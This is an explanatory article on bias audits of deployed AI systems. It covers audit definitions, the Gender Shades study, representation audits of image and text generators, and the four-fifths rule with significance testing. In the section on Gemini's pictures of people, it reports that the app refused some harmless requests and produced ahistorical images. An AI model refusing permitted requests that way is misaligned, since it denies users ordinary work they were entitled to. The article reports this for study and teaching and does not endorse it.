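# Bias audits of deployed AI systems and their role in accountability

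## What a bias audit is

In a bias audit, people who did not build an AI system examine whether it treats groups differently, such as women and men or Black and white applicants. The aim is to make those responsible for the system answer for the result. Auditors have examined software that ranks job applicants, predicts reoffending, recognises faces and guides child-welfare decisions. The vendor supplies the software, and the deployer uses it on people. They are often different organisations, and the findings may concern either or both.

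The word "audit" is used loosely in this field. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, a policy paper from a US think tank, warns that a law containing the word may require a rigorous outside review or only a self-assessment. Self-assessment is common. Of 136 provisions on evaluating general-purpose AI in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party, with some offering a choice. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit more strictly, as an independent assessment of an identified target against stated expectations, for the purpose of accountability. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), on software that interprets DNA evidence, and *Impact Matters!* (2026), on the sustainability of AI projects, use the same wording.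 A bias audit is an audit of this kind in which the expectations concern how groups are treated.

Independence here means separation from the engineering team, not necessarily from the company. Employees can audit their employer's product if the company keeps them adequately apart from the people who built it. Others set a stricter standard. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits that look at how the parts of an AI system work together, requires an independent auditor for a proper audit and finds that most of the audits it covers had no outside auditor. The looser definition includes useful work done inside companies, but it also means that the word "independent" on a report guarantees rather little.

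A bias audit needs a specific target, preferably a system already in use. If a vendor keeps its product closed, auditors can test a public component instead. One audit of Proctorio, a program that monitors online exams, tested the open-source vision library it was built on. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that a finding should apply to a defined service or decision process, never to a developer or a family of models. The same language model may screen job applicants and draft emails, and perhaps only the screening needs outside scrutiny. If the deployer moves to a new version of the model, the old finding needs to be reviewed.

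Auditors need stated expectations to judge whether a measured difference counts as a finding. These expectations can be as vague as a list of ethical principles or as exact as a numerical threshold.

### Benchmarks and impact assessments

A fairness benchmark is a fixed set of test items that anyone can use to score a model. Benchmarks are easy to reuse, but a score need not correspond to any decision about a real person, and no particular person or organisation is accountable for it. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022), on benchmarks for language models, accepts that such tests are distant from real outcomes but expects uneven performance to lead to harm later. That expectation is reasonable, but it can mislead readers about where the harm arises. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) examined a hiring pipeline in which language models first retrieved résumés and then summarised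 them, and found that the bias came mainly from retrieval. A benchmark of the summaries alone would have missed most of it. When Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audits, they excluded papers that studied fairness in the abstract.

An impact assessment is broader than a bias audit. *Examining the Black Box* (2020), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, uses the term for a study of a system's possible effects on society before anyone uses it, or its actual effects on a population afterwards. The institute's *Working it out* describes a bias audit as targeted rather than comprehensive. An impact assessment of a hiring tool might cover privacy, recruiters' work and the effect on local employment, all of which a good bias audit of the same tool could leave out.

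### The four stages

Birhane and colleagues describe four stages, though not every audit goes through all of them. Suppose a supermarket chain uses a vendor's tool to score job applications and passes only the high scorers to a recruiter.

1. **Finding the harm.** An advice centre hears from several women whom the tool rejected within minutes. The auditor settles on the target (this tool, as this chain uses it), the groups to compare and the harm to look for, which is a lower chance of reaching the recruiter.
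2. **Choosing the standard.** The auditor adopts the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb. It treats a group's selection rate, meaning the share of its members who get the favourable result, as evidence of adverse impact if it falls below four-fifths of the rate for the most selected group. Adverse impact is a substantially lower selection rate for a group that discrimination law protects, whatever anyone intended.
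3. **Measuring.** The tool passed 180 of 600 men, or 30%, and 80 of 400 women, or 20%. Dividing 20 by 30 gives an impact ratio of about 0.67, which is under 0.8.
4. **Communicating.** The auditor takes the result to the chain, the vendor, a regulator or the press.

The arithmetic in a bias audit is easier than deciding which groups to compare, which standard to apply and who should receive the results. If the complaints had come from older applicants, the auditor might never have compared women with men. If the standard had been equal accuracy, the auditor would have needed to know how well the rejected applicants would have done the job, as well as the selection figures. If the results go to the vendor in a memo, the vendor may quietly fix the system or do nothing, and applicants will probably never learn which.

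### Who audits, and when

An auditor is internal if employed or paid by the organisation whose system is under audit, and external if they have no contract with it. A consultancy paid by that organisation is therefore internal, even if it legally counts as independent, as the auditors of large online platforms do under the European Union's Digital Services Act.

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues, 2022) further divides internal auditors into first-party auditors, who are on staff, and second-party auditors, who are contractors. In a first-party audit, Amazon staff found that an experimental hiring algorithm discriminated against women, and the company abandoned it. Second-party audits are harder to classify. Two academics audited the screening company pymetrics as its contractors, and when pymetrics promoted the result as a third-party audit, other researchers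 objected in an open letter that the company had funded the study and its employees had co-written it. ProPublica, a US investigative newsroom, was clearly a third party when it analysed COMPAS, a score that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants.

Staff and contractors can usually see more of the system than outsiders can, but companies seldom publish their findings, while outsiders can publish but are limited by the information and access they can get. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who receives access to their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe the models risk losing that access.

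The timing of an audit involves a trade-off. An audit before deployment can prevent a faulty tool from being used on anyone, but the auditor has to guess who will apply. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, point out that many auditors test a system on the population in its training data, which may be quite unlike the people it later judges. They criticise the consultancy ORCAA's audit of the screening company HireVue on this ground, because ORCAA reported no bias in the assessment but gave no details of the dataset behind that conclusion. An audit after deployment can use real decisions, but by then some people have already lost out. Some audits take place between these two stages, during a restricted release, while the developer is still revising the system.

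### From paired testers to platforms

Bias auditing draws as much on civil-rights testing as on accountancy. *Discrimination as an Object of Measurement* (Turner and James, 2015) traces paired testing to community audits of American housing in the 1950s. Two testers, matched on income and housing needs, asked the same landlord or agent about the same type of home. The only obvious difference between them was race, and each separately recorded how the visit went.

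In the late 1960s, researchers in England doubted that employers and landlords would be candid if interviewed, so they sent them sets of three applicants, usually a white English person, a white immigrant and a Black applicant. As Gaddis (2018) recounts in *Audit Studies*, the results contributed to the 1968 law against racial discrimination in jobs and housing. In 1969, researchers ran the first test by post, sending 256 fictitious applications for 128 jobs. In 1977, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) ran 3,264 paired tests in 40 metropolitan areas and found widespread discrimination against Black people looking for homes. The Urban Institute, a US research organisation, extended the in-person method to large-scale tests of hiring in 1989 and 1990.

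Even carefully matched testers can be treated differently by chance, for example if someone else rents the flat between their visits. Researchers therefore often report the share of tests that favoured the white tester minus the share that favoured the minority tester. Turner and James regard this net figure as closer to systematic disadvantage than the raw share of tests that favoured the white tester, which includes differences due to chance. But if some landlords do favour minority tenants, the net figure will understate how often other landlords discriminate against minority tenants.

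These large surveys measured discrimination across a market without pursuing individual landlords. In its more recent studies, HUD received the individual results on condition that nobody used them as evidence in litigation, although they could guide later enforcement tests. Many later job studies sent each employer only one applicant, so they could not identify which employers discriminated. Vecchione and colleagues call this "villainy without villains", a phrase they borrow from two historians of the method.

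In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed applying the audit study to online platforms run by companies such as Google and Facebook. They argued that, with so few firms in each market, an audit would have to focus on one named company and would resemble investigative reporting more than a survey. They also expected the companies to fight back. Their five designs ranged from reading the code to having paid users or unpaid volunteers act as testers. They thought human testers were the most promising option, partly because US computer-misuse law threatened researchers who used automated accounts. The term "audit" has since spread well beyond experiments, and many algorithm audits now compare outcomes or error rates in existing records, without testers or experimental manipulation.

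### Accountability

A named target makes accountability possible but does not create it. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a study of European governance, Bovens (2007) defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences need only be possible, and they can be informal, such as a ruined reputation. Transparency alone is not enough, because information can be public without any particular body examining it.

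In the supermarket example, the chain is the actor, and a regulator that can question and fine it is a forum. The auditor is usually neither. Bovens makes a similar point about ombudsmen, who can expose bad administration but often have to leave enforcement to others. Even a technically excellent audit can have no effect if no forum takes it up.

*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* describes "audit washing", in which a poor bias audit does damage by lending credibility to a poor system. The paper cites studies of New York City's audit law for hiring tools, which found that an audit can meet the legal requirements and still be an incomplete check for bias.

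### Two kinds of harm, three framings

*Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) credits Barocas and colleagues (2017) with the distinction between allocative and representational harms, which much of the field now uses. An allocative harm occurs when members of a group unfairly lose access to an opportunity or resource, such as a job or a loan. A representational harm affects how people see a group and therefore its standing in society. Its forms include stereotypes and erasure, which occurs when, for example, a system fails to recognise people of colour at all.

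Allocation harms happen at an identifiable moment, while *The Ethics of AI in Education* (2024) describes portrayal harms as long-term processes that affect beliefs and attitudes. A lost job is therefore easier to count than a stereotype. The two kinds of harm also overlap. As an example of a demeaning harm, *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) lists an older finding that online searches for names associated with Black people brought up more advertisements containing the word "arrest". An employer who saw such an advertisement when looking up an applicant might well have decided against an interview.

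An audit's framing is the main question it is designed to answer, which concerns representation, harm or consent. This division is a way to organise a crowded field. It comes from no single source, and audits often mix the three.

Representation concerns who appears in a system's data and outputs, and how. An auditor might count how many faces of each skin tone are in a training set, or how many women appear in image search results for "doctor". These audits usually find portrayal harms, but gaps in data can also affect allocation. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites automated exam marking that performed unevenly for students whose backgrounds were missing from the training data.

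Under the harm framing, the auditor asks who ends up worse off. The auditor may examine records of past decisions, as with COMPAS, or test the system with inputs that differ only in a signal of group membership. Most of these audits concern how systems allocate resources or opportunities.

Consent is about whether people agreed to the use of their data. It fits least easily under the word "bias", since a company could take everyone's data without permission and treat all groups alike. It becomes a question of bias when taking data without permission affects some groups more than others, or when some groups are less able to refuse. Costanza-Chock and colleagues list both data consent and bias as subjects of AI audits. Regulators can also penalize violations of consent, and *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) gives the example of the UK Information Commissioner's Office fining TikTok for improper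 use of children's data.

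## Auditing representation in data and outputs

A representation audit consists mostly of counting how many people from each group appear in a system's training or test data, or in the text and images it produces, and comparing the counts with some standard. Disputes tend to be about how the auditor sorted people into groups, or whether the standard was the right one.

### Datasets and test sets

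Birhane and colleagues treat data audits as a separate type because these audits tend to need different methods from product audits. Companies seldom disclose their training data, so many auditors examine open datasets and try to generalise from them to the industry.

The auditor first chooses categories, such as sex, age or skin type, and labels each person in the dataset. The auditor then calculates each group's share of the dataset and compares it with the group's share of a reference population, such as the residents of the country where a company will sell the system. If the dataset is a test set, the auditor can also run a system on it and report the accuracy for each group and each intersection of groups, such as darker-skinned women.

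The collections of web pages used to train current models are too large to label by hand. In *SoUnD Framework*, a guide from Google Research, Díaz, Dev and colleagues propose asking which people appear in such a collection, what else is in it, and how the two are associated. They tried this on C4, a collection of English web text, and counted about 80 million male pronouns and just under 50 million female ones. They had no reliable way to tell a singular "they" from a plural one, so the count left out non-binary people. Words for old age appeared most often near words such as "dementia" and "degeneration", which a count of older people alone would have missed.

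Another example was LAION-400M, a set of 400 million captioned images. Pornography was among the main topics linked to several terms for sexual identity, a kind of association that queer communities have also audited themselves. Filtering out the sexual content could remove nearly half the appearances of some of these terms. A developer who corrected the stereotype this way would reduce the group's representation in the data and might then have to add other material about it.

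### Gender Shades

The best-known representation audit, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), examined software that guesses from a photograph whether a face is a man's or a woman's. It began with two existing test sets: IJB-A, a US government benchmark, and Adience, which researchers had built to test gender and age classification.

"Gender Shades" sorted faces by skin type instead of race, because people with the same racial label can look very different and the labels vary between countries. It used the Fitzpatrick system, six skin types that dermatologists use to judge skin cancer risk. It merged types I to III into "lighter" and types IV to VI into "darker", so that a face rated one type too high or too low would usually stay in the same group. For sex, it used the labels "female" and "male", as the commercial products did, but acknowledged that two labels cannot describe gender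 adequately and ignore transgender people.

For the paper "Gender Shades", one of its two authors labelled the skin type of 500 people in the face dataset IJB-A and 2,194 in another, Adience. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience. Other researchers had already estimated that LFW, a collection of celebrity faces that had long been the standard test for face recognition, was 77.5% male and 83.5% white. The developers of one system had reported 97.35% accuracy on LFW with no breakdown by race or gender.

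Buolamwini and Gebru then built a test set from the official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, whose parliaments had many women and together covered a wide range of skin types. Three annotators labelled the photographs, and a dermatologist decided the final skin types. In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru ran the set through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company. The table shows the make-up of IJB-A and the new set, followed by the share of faces that each product assigned to the wrong sex.

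| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of IJB-A | 4.4% | 16.0% | 20.2% | 59.4% | 100% |
| Share of the new test set | 21.3% | 25.0% | 23.3% | 30.3% | 100% |
| Microsoft, error rate | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++, error rate | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM, error rate | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

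The Face++ results are the clearest argument for looking at intersections of gender and skin tone. Most of the system's errors were on darker-skinned women, while it did very well on darker-skinned men and quite well on lighter-skinned women. Its error rates of 21.3% for all women and 16.5% for all darker-skinned people don't show this difference.

The European photographs tended to be sharper than the African ones, so poor image quality might have explained the gap. To check, Gender Shades looked at South Africa alone, where the photographs were consistent and the members of parliament included both lighter- and darker-skinned people. The error rates for darker-skinned women there were 23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM, so image quality cannot be the whole explanation. Skin colour may not be either, since the paper suggests that the products' training data may have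 lacked certain face shapes or ways of presenting gender that are more common among darker-skinned people. A re-audit later found that the three companies had narrowed their gaps.

### How an average hides a small group

An overall error rate is an average in which large groups count for more. IBM's product was wrong about 12.1% of the new test set. Suppose it had made mistakes at the same rate in each group on a test set with the make-up of IJB-A. The overall figure would then have been:

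0.044 × 34.7% + 0.160 × 12.0% + 0.202 × 7.1% + 0.594 × 0.3% ≈ 5.1%

The product's measured overall error would fall by more than half, although it would still be wrong about one in three darker-skinned women. For Microsoft, the same calculation reduces the overall error from 6.3% to about 2.2%, and a vendor could truthfully quote either figure.

Reporting each group separately helps only if the group is large enough. Darker women were 4.4% of the 500 people in IJB-A, which is 22 women. When an auditor measures an error rate *p* on *n* people, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

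1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If the true error rate is 35%, a test on 22 women has a margin of error of 20 percentage points either way. An auditor could easily have measured 20% or 50% and drawn quite different conclusions about the same product. The new test set had about 271 darker-skinned women, which brings the margin under 6 points. Halving the margin requires four times as many people.

Perfect scores on small groups can be especially misleading. None of the three products made a mistake on the lighter-skinned women in the South African parliament, but there were only about 27 such women. A product that misclassifies one such woman in ten would still get all 27 right about 6% of the time. Dividing the group further, by age for instance, would leave very few women in each subgroup.

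A good test set usually should not match the population's proportions, because the auditor would then measure small groups less precisely. If a group makes up 2% of a country, a proportional sample would need more than 13,000 people to include 271 of its members. Groups of equal size give the auditor similar precision for each one. This statistical reason for equal shares has no bearing on whether an image generator should show every group equally often.

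### Auditing generated images

To audit a system's outputs, an auditor writes a fixed set of prompts and runs each one many times, because the system's answers vary from run to run. The auditor, or more often software, labels the people in the results by apparent race or gender. The auditor then compares each group's share with a reference.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can change an audit's findings. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) asked two commercial image generators for "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", 400 times each. Software coded 99.2% of the pictures of "a human being" from OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 as men, but only 27.5% of its pictures of "someone". Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image mostly produced women whatever the wording. The same software coded at least 95% of each generator's people as white. An audit with only one prompt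 could have found that OpenAI's generator favoured men or that it favoured women, depending on the wording.

The number of images matters for the same reason as the number of faces in a test set. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) made 100 images per occupation with each of four versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, which gives a margin of error of up to 9.8 percentage points for each occupation. In 16 of the 80 combinations of occupation and version, the split was too close to even for them to say which sex predominated. The overall pattern was clearer because they pooled 2,000 images per version. Men made up 77.0% of the people in images from the oldest version, 81.0% from the later SDXL and 70.1% from the newest of the four, so an upgrade could make the imbalance worse.

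In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) compared generated images with US census data. They wrote 150 prompts that never mentioned race, one for each of 50 occupations, 50 places and 50 surnames, such as "a person from Baltimore" or "a person with the last name Chen". Three generators, Imagen 4 Fast, Flux Schnell and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, each made 100 images per prompt. The prompts also asked for the plain style of an identity photograph, which made the faces easier to classify but which most users don't ask for. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then assigned each face to one racial category.

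Total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares, summarises the results. Suppose a city is 50% white, 40% Black and 10% Asian, while a generator's pictures of its residents are 85% white, 10% Black and 5% Asian. The differences are 35, 30 and 5 points, and half their sum is 35 points, or 0.35. This means 35% of the pictures would have to change group for their shares to match the city's. The average distance was 0.310 for Flux, 0.312 for Imagen and 0.452 for Stable Diffusion.

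Those figures make Stable Diffusion look the worst of the three, but it also produced the darkest and most varied skin tones. Imagen came much closer to the census overall, yet it never reached the census share of Black people for any prompt where that share was above 5%. The distance adds up the gaps for all groups, so a school that mainly wanted Black pupils to see people like themselves could choose the wrong generator if it relied on that measure.

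A count also gives little information about how the people in the images look. In all three generators, the faces coded as Black resembled one another more than the faces in other groups did. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues, 2026) compared the attractiveness of 51,300 faces from 27 generators, using prompts that named a racial or national group but never mentioned looks. In every generator, the faces of white people scored higher than those of Black or Nigerian people on both of the study's main automated measures.

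Those measures were trained on human ratings and could simply have favoured white faces, so the researchers also applied them to photographs of real people. On one measure, the gap between white and Black people was 0.23 standard deviations in the photographs and 0.61 in the generated faces, so bias in the measure cannot explain the whole gap in the generated faces. The researchers also ran a hiring experiment with 570 people. Participants who had seen applications with especially attractive AI-generated faces gave lower ratings to candidates with photographs of real people. This is some of the more direct evidence that portrayal can affect who gets an opportunity, although the vacancy was simulated and the researchers chose the generated faces for their attractiveness.

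### Auditing generated text

van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, applied the method to language models. They asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium to invent workers in 41 US occupations. Each model wrote 10,000 profiles per occupation, except DeepSeek, which wrote 1,000. The required format included fields for gender and ethnicity, so the models labelled their own characters and the researchers did not have to guess. They then compared the results with US labour statistics.

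The workers the models invented varied much less than real workforces do. In the typical occupation, every worker that DeepSeek or Mistral invented had the same gender. Gemini spread its characters more evenly across racial groups than the other models, but it still made 99.9% of housekeepers Hispanic. Someone who asks for one profile would not notice this, but a company that uses many such profiles in a training course or as test users would get nearly the same person repeatedly.

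The researchers distinguish a general shift from exaggeration. Adding ten percentage points to the share of women in every occupation is a shift. Exaggeration widens existing differences, for example by turning a job that is 60% female into one that is 95% female, and a job that is 40% female into one that is 5% female. The models overrepresented Asian workers overall, most of all in jobs where they were already common. They underrepresented Black workers by 9 percentage points on average and included almost none in many occupations, though some models still portrayed many security guards and bus drivers as Black.

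Some results went against stereotype. Only 23% of American chefs are women, yet all four models generated mostly female chefs, and Gemini also generated mostly female engineers. Three of the four models tended to give men and women in the same job identical salaries, whereas in reality men earned more, with a median gap of $7,592 a year across the occupations studied. A novelist might welcome equal pay as a default, but it would mislead anyone who used the profiles to study pay.

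The largest racial gap was for white workers, who were about 31 points below their share in the US statistics, while Hispanic workers were 17 points above theirs. But the statistics can count the same person as both white and Hispanic, whereas the models gave fewer than 1% of their characters more than one label. Part of the gap for white workers must therefore come from this difference in counting. Double counting explains much less of the near-absence of Black workers.

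### Choosing the reference

All these comparisons depend on what the auditor thinks the numbers should have been. In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to invent a chief executive in the United States, 30 times each. Depending on the model, 77% to 100% of the characters were women. Women make up 33.0% of actual US chief executives and 49.8% of residents, and an equal split between the sexes would be 50.0%. Even the model with the fewest women was 44 percentage points above the workforce figure and 27 above the population figure. An auditor who thinks invented characters need not match any real group might not count either gap as a finding.

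Auditors often use the workforce as a reference because governments publish figures for each occupation. It suits labour market simulations and historical reconstructions, which are meant to be accurate. Zheng and colleagues argue that in other cases its use must be justified separately, since today's workforce is partly a product of discrimination and unequal education. A model that matched it perfectly would reproduce their effects. Mucher and colleagues give the example of US lawyers, of whom about 5% are Black, and ask whether pictures of lawyers should match that figure.

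Workforce figures are also inexact because they depend on how an occupation is defined. Gupta and Brown found that 8% to 20% of the cleaners in their images were women. US statistics have no single category for cleaners, so Gupta and Brown used a weighted average of 46%. Women are about 29% of janitors and 89% of maids and housekeepers, so the shortfall is 9 to 21 percentage points if "cleaner" means a janitor and 69 to 81 points if it means a maid. For scientists, they used an overall figure of 48%, but women are only about 20% of physicists, compared with 75% of psychologists. Women were at most 18% of the scientists in the images, which is far below the overall figure but close to the share for physicists.

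The reference for comparison also varies by country. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) grouped occupations by the share of women working in them in Finland and acknowledged that some would belong in other groups elsewhere. Its main result would probably hold in other countries because the gap was so large. DALL·E 3, an OpenAI image generator, showed women in fewer than half of its pictures of jobs in which over 90% of Finnish workers are women.

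Zheng and colleagues prefer to compare outputs with the resident population when a prompt names a place and a job but has no special purpose. They reason that an invented chief executive is not a sample of real ones, so everyone who lives in the country has an equal claim to be represented. They present this as a premise that others may reject. It also requires a decision about which population to use. Stable Diffusion's high share of Asian faces was far from the share in the US census, but Mucher and colleagues point out that it was closer to the share in the world population. There seems to be little reason to rely on the US census alone for a generator with users in a hundred countries.

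Equal shares are the simplest to calculate and give small groups the most visibility. They also depend on how the auditor divides people up. With four racial groups, the target for Black lawyers is a quarter of all lawyers, and adding a fifth group cuts it to a fifth. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of the field, criticises automated audits for adopting equal shares without a well-justified target. Auditors sometimes use equal shares because they lack statistics. *OASIS Uncovers* (2025) had no figures on facial hair, so it assumed that half of all men wear a moustache and concluded that about 25.5% of pictures of Mexicans should show one.

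The choice of reference can matter as much as the system. When Zheng and colleagues replaced population shares with equal shares as the reference and changed nothing else, individual scores moved by around 0.3 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The combined score for race, religion and sexual orientation improved for all six models. An auditor can reduce the problem by publishing results against more than one reference and explaining which one suits the system's use.

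Mucher and colleagues report how far a system's output differs from census figures without calling the difference unfair, and let the buyer set the target. One school district might want pictures that match the demographics of its area, while another might want pictures of lawyers to include a higher share of Black people than the profession does today. They also have a legal reason for this approach, arguing that a US public body that required AI companies to meet racial quotas in their output could violate the Constitution, whereas one that only asked for measurements would face less legal risk.

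### Gemini's pictures of people

In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini app from generating images of people, three weeks after launching the feature. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) reported outrage over pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and over the app's apparent refusal to show white people.

Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the app to show a range of people because its users live all over the world and someone who asks for football players probably does not want them all to be of one ethnicity. The tuning failed to account for prompts that clearly should not produce a range. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

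Showing a range of people is a defensible aim for a prompt about football players, but images of a German soldier in 1943 should have followed the historical record, and the app's did not. An audit that tested only present-day occupations would have missed this error and might even have rated the app well for diversity. Counting the people in the images would also have missed the refusals, because a refused prompt produces no image. Auditors therefore need to include prompts for which variety would be a mistake, and to report how often the system gives no usable answer.

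### What a headcount leaves out

Representation audits are good at finding missing groups, stereotyped portrayals and uneven accuracy, but they don't assess whether the system's task is worth doing. Even if Microsoft had reduced its error rate to zero for everyone, its product would still have sorted strangers into two sexes by their faces.

The figures also don't show how people use the output. Mistaking a woman for a man is a nuisance in a photo album but could be much worse at a security gate. Buolamwini and Gebru note that a group can be scarce in test sets even though the technology is often used on them. They cite an investigation which found that US police were more likely to stop African Americans and run face recognition searches on them. Better accuracy for that group would reduce false matches, but it could also encourage the police to search more often.

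Representation audits also leave out where the data came from. An audit that finds too few dark-skinned faces in a dataset gives the developer a reason to collect more, and the quickest way may be to use people's photographs without asking them. Buolamwini and Gebru used official photographs under permissive licences and said that consent and redress were outside the scope of their work. FHIBE, a more recent face benchmark, uses images of people who gave their consent.

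### The objection to coding by appearance

Critics object that an auditor who codes faces by race or gender treats a disputed social category as a visible fact, and so reinforces it. Audit results give this objection some support. Mucher and colleagues had two members of their team code 300 images and compared their answers with the software's. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the two people scored 0.786 with each other and an average of 0.715 with the software. For the Hispanic category, agreement was only 0.463. Being Hispanic is a matter of origin, as the researchers acknowledge, and Hispanic people can have any appearance. A single agreement figure would have hidden the low score for this category, just as overall accuracy can hide poor performance on a small group.

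Other signals have similar problems. Díaz and colleagues point out that Hispanic surnames are common in the Philippines as well as in Latin America. They decline to give auditors a fixed list of identities. Measuring skin tone avoids racial labels, but three of the six Fitzpatrick types can describe people seen as white, which leaves only three for everyone else. Balestri noticed that the generators often gave women blusher, which made their measured skin tone darker.

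The objection to labeling people by appearance is strongest when the people are real, because they might disagree with the label and asking them would be better. A generated face has no real person to ask, and its effect depends on how viewers see it. Apparent race is then reasonable to measure, provided that the coders resemble the audience and the auditor reports where the coders disagreed. Most image audits use one program that gives each face one label, often from a list with only two genders. The results leave out people who do not fit the list, so an audit meant to find missing groups cannot detect their absence.

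## Auditing harm from records of decisions

To find out whether anyone lost a job or went to jail because of a system, an auditor can examine the records that an organisation keeps when it uses the system on people. A stereotyped picture or a gap in a dataset does not by itself show such harm. At a minimum, the records need to give each person's group and result, so the auditor can compare how often each group got the favourable result. If the records also show what happened later, such as whether the police arrested a defendant again, the auditor can compare how often the system was wrong about each group.

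### The four-fifths rule

The usual test for hiring software is the four-fifths rule, which comes from US employment law. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against discrimination at work, and other federal agencies adopted it in 1978 as part of their guidelines on how employers select staff. The auditor in the supermarket example applied the rule to two groups. With more groups, according to the EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the guidelines, the employer divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate and checks whether any of the resulting impact ratios is below 0.8.

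In the agency's example, an employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. The impact ratios are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, so only the ratio for American Indian applicants indicates adverse impact.

The EEOC calls this a rule of thumb, meant to direct enforcement agencies' attention to serious gaps. An employer with a ratio below 0.8 has not necessarily broken the law, since it can defend its procedure with evidence that it is a valid way of choosing people for the job. A ratio above 0.8 does not clear the employer either, because when nearly everyone passes, the ratio can hide a large difference in how often each group is rejected. In the agency's example, a ban on applicants with arrest records would exclude 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of white people. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, a ratio of 0.94, but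 the ban excludes Hispanic people two and a half times as often, and the agency would treat this as adverse impact.

Small numbers cause the opposite problem. If an employer hires 3 of 20 men and 1 of 10 women, the impact ratio is 0.67, but with one more woman and one fewer man the women would have been ahead by 20% to 10%. Auditors therefore add a significance test, which measures how easily chance could produce a gap. For two groups with selection rates *s*₁ and *s*₂, *n*₁ and *n*₂ applicants, and an overall selection rate *p*, the auditor calculates:

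*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂))

If the two groups had the same underlying chance of selection, *z* would be more than 1.96 above or below zero about one time in twenty. In the supermarket example, the tool passed 180 of 600 men and 80 of 400 women, so the overall rate is 26%. The numerator is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10, the denominator is about 0.028, and *z* is about 3.5, which makes chance a poor explanation. If the tool had passed 9 of 30 men and 4 of 20 women, the selection rates and the impact ratio would be the same, but *z* would be only 0.8.

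Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that comparing one ratio with a fixed threshold raises false alarms about small groups and misses real gaps in large ones. Ferrara proposes tests that adapt to group size and identify groups with too little data to decide. But the EEOC had a reason not to rely mainly on significance tests, which often fail to confirm even a large, real difference in a small sample. A non-significant result for 20 women is a lack of evidence, and an auditor should not report it as a pass.

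The guidelines apply the rule to the whole selection process for a job before applying it to any single part. Under the text published by the EEOC (2024), agencies will not usually act against one component if the process as a whole has no adverse impact. A screening tool could therefore reject a disproportionate number of women while recruiters offset this by favouring the women who remained. This would not help the women the tool rejected, which is a good reason to audit the tool separately.

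The rule's legal future is uncertain. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), part of the US Justice Department, concluded that the EEOC's reading of employment law, including the guidelines, is unconstitutional. The Justice Department says that the guidelines pressured employers into racial discrimination, because employers could be liable for unequal results regardless of intent. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former EEOC leaders dispute this and point to many years of Supreme Court decisions that raised no such conflict. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 withdrawing its part of the guidelines, with effect from January 2027. Employers could still be liable for adverse impact after the withdrawal, as Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out. The calculation remains useful to auditors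 whatever its standing in federal law.

### How pooling hides bias

An auditor who has records from several jobs can get the wrong answer by adding them together. Here a vendor's tool screens applicants for two jobs:

| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 80 of 100 pass | 40 of 100 pass | 0.50 |
| Job 2 | 40 of 100 pass | 80 of 100 pass | 0.50 |
| Both jobs | 120 of 200 pass | 120 of 200 pass | 1.00 |

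Selection rates for both jobs fail the four-fifths rule badly, against group B in job 1 and against group A in job 2, but the two groups' pooled rates are identical. The higher selection rate for group B in job 2 does not help someone from group B who wants job 1.

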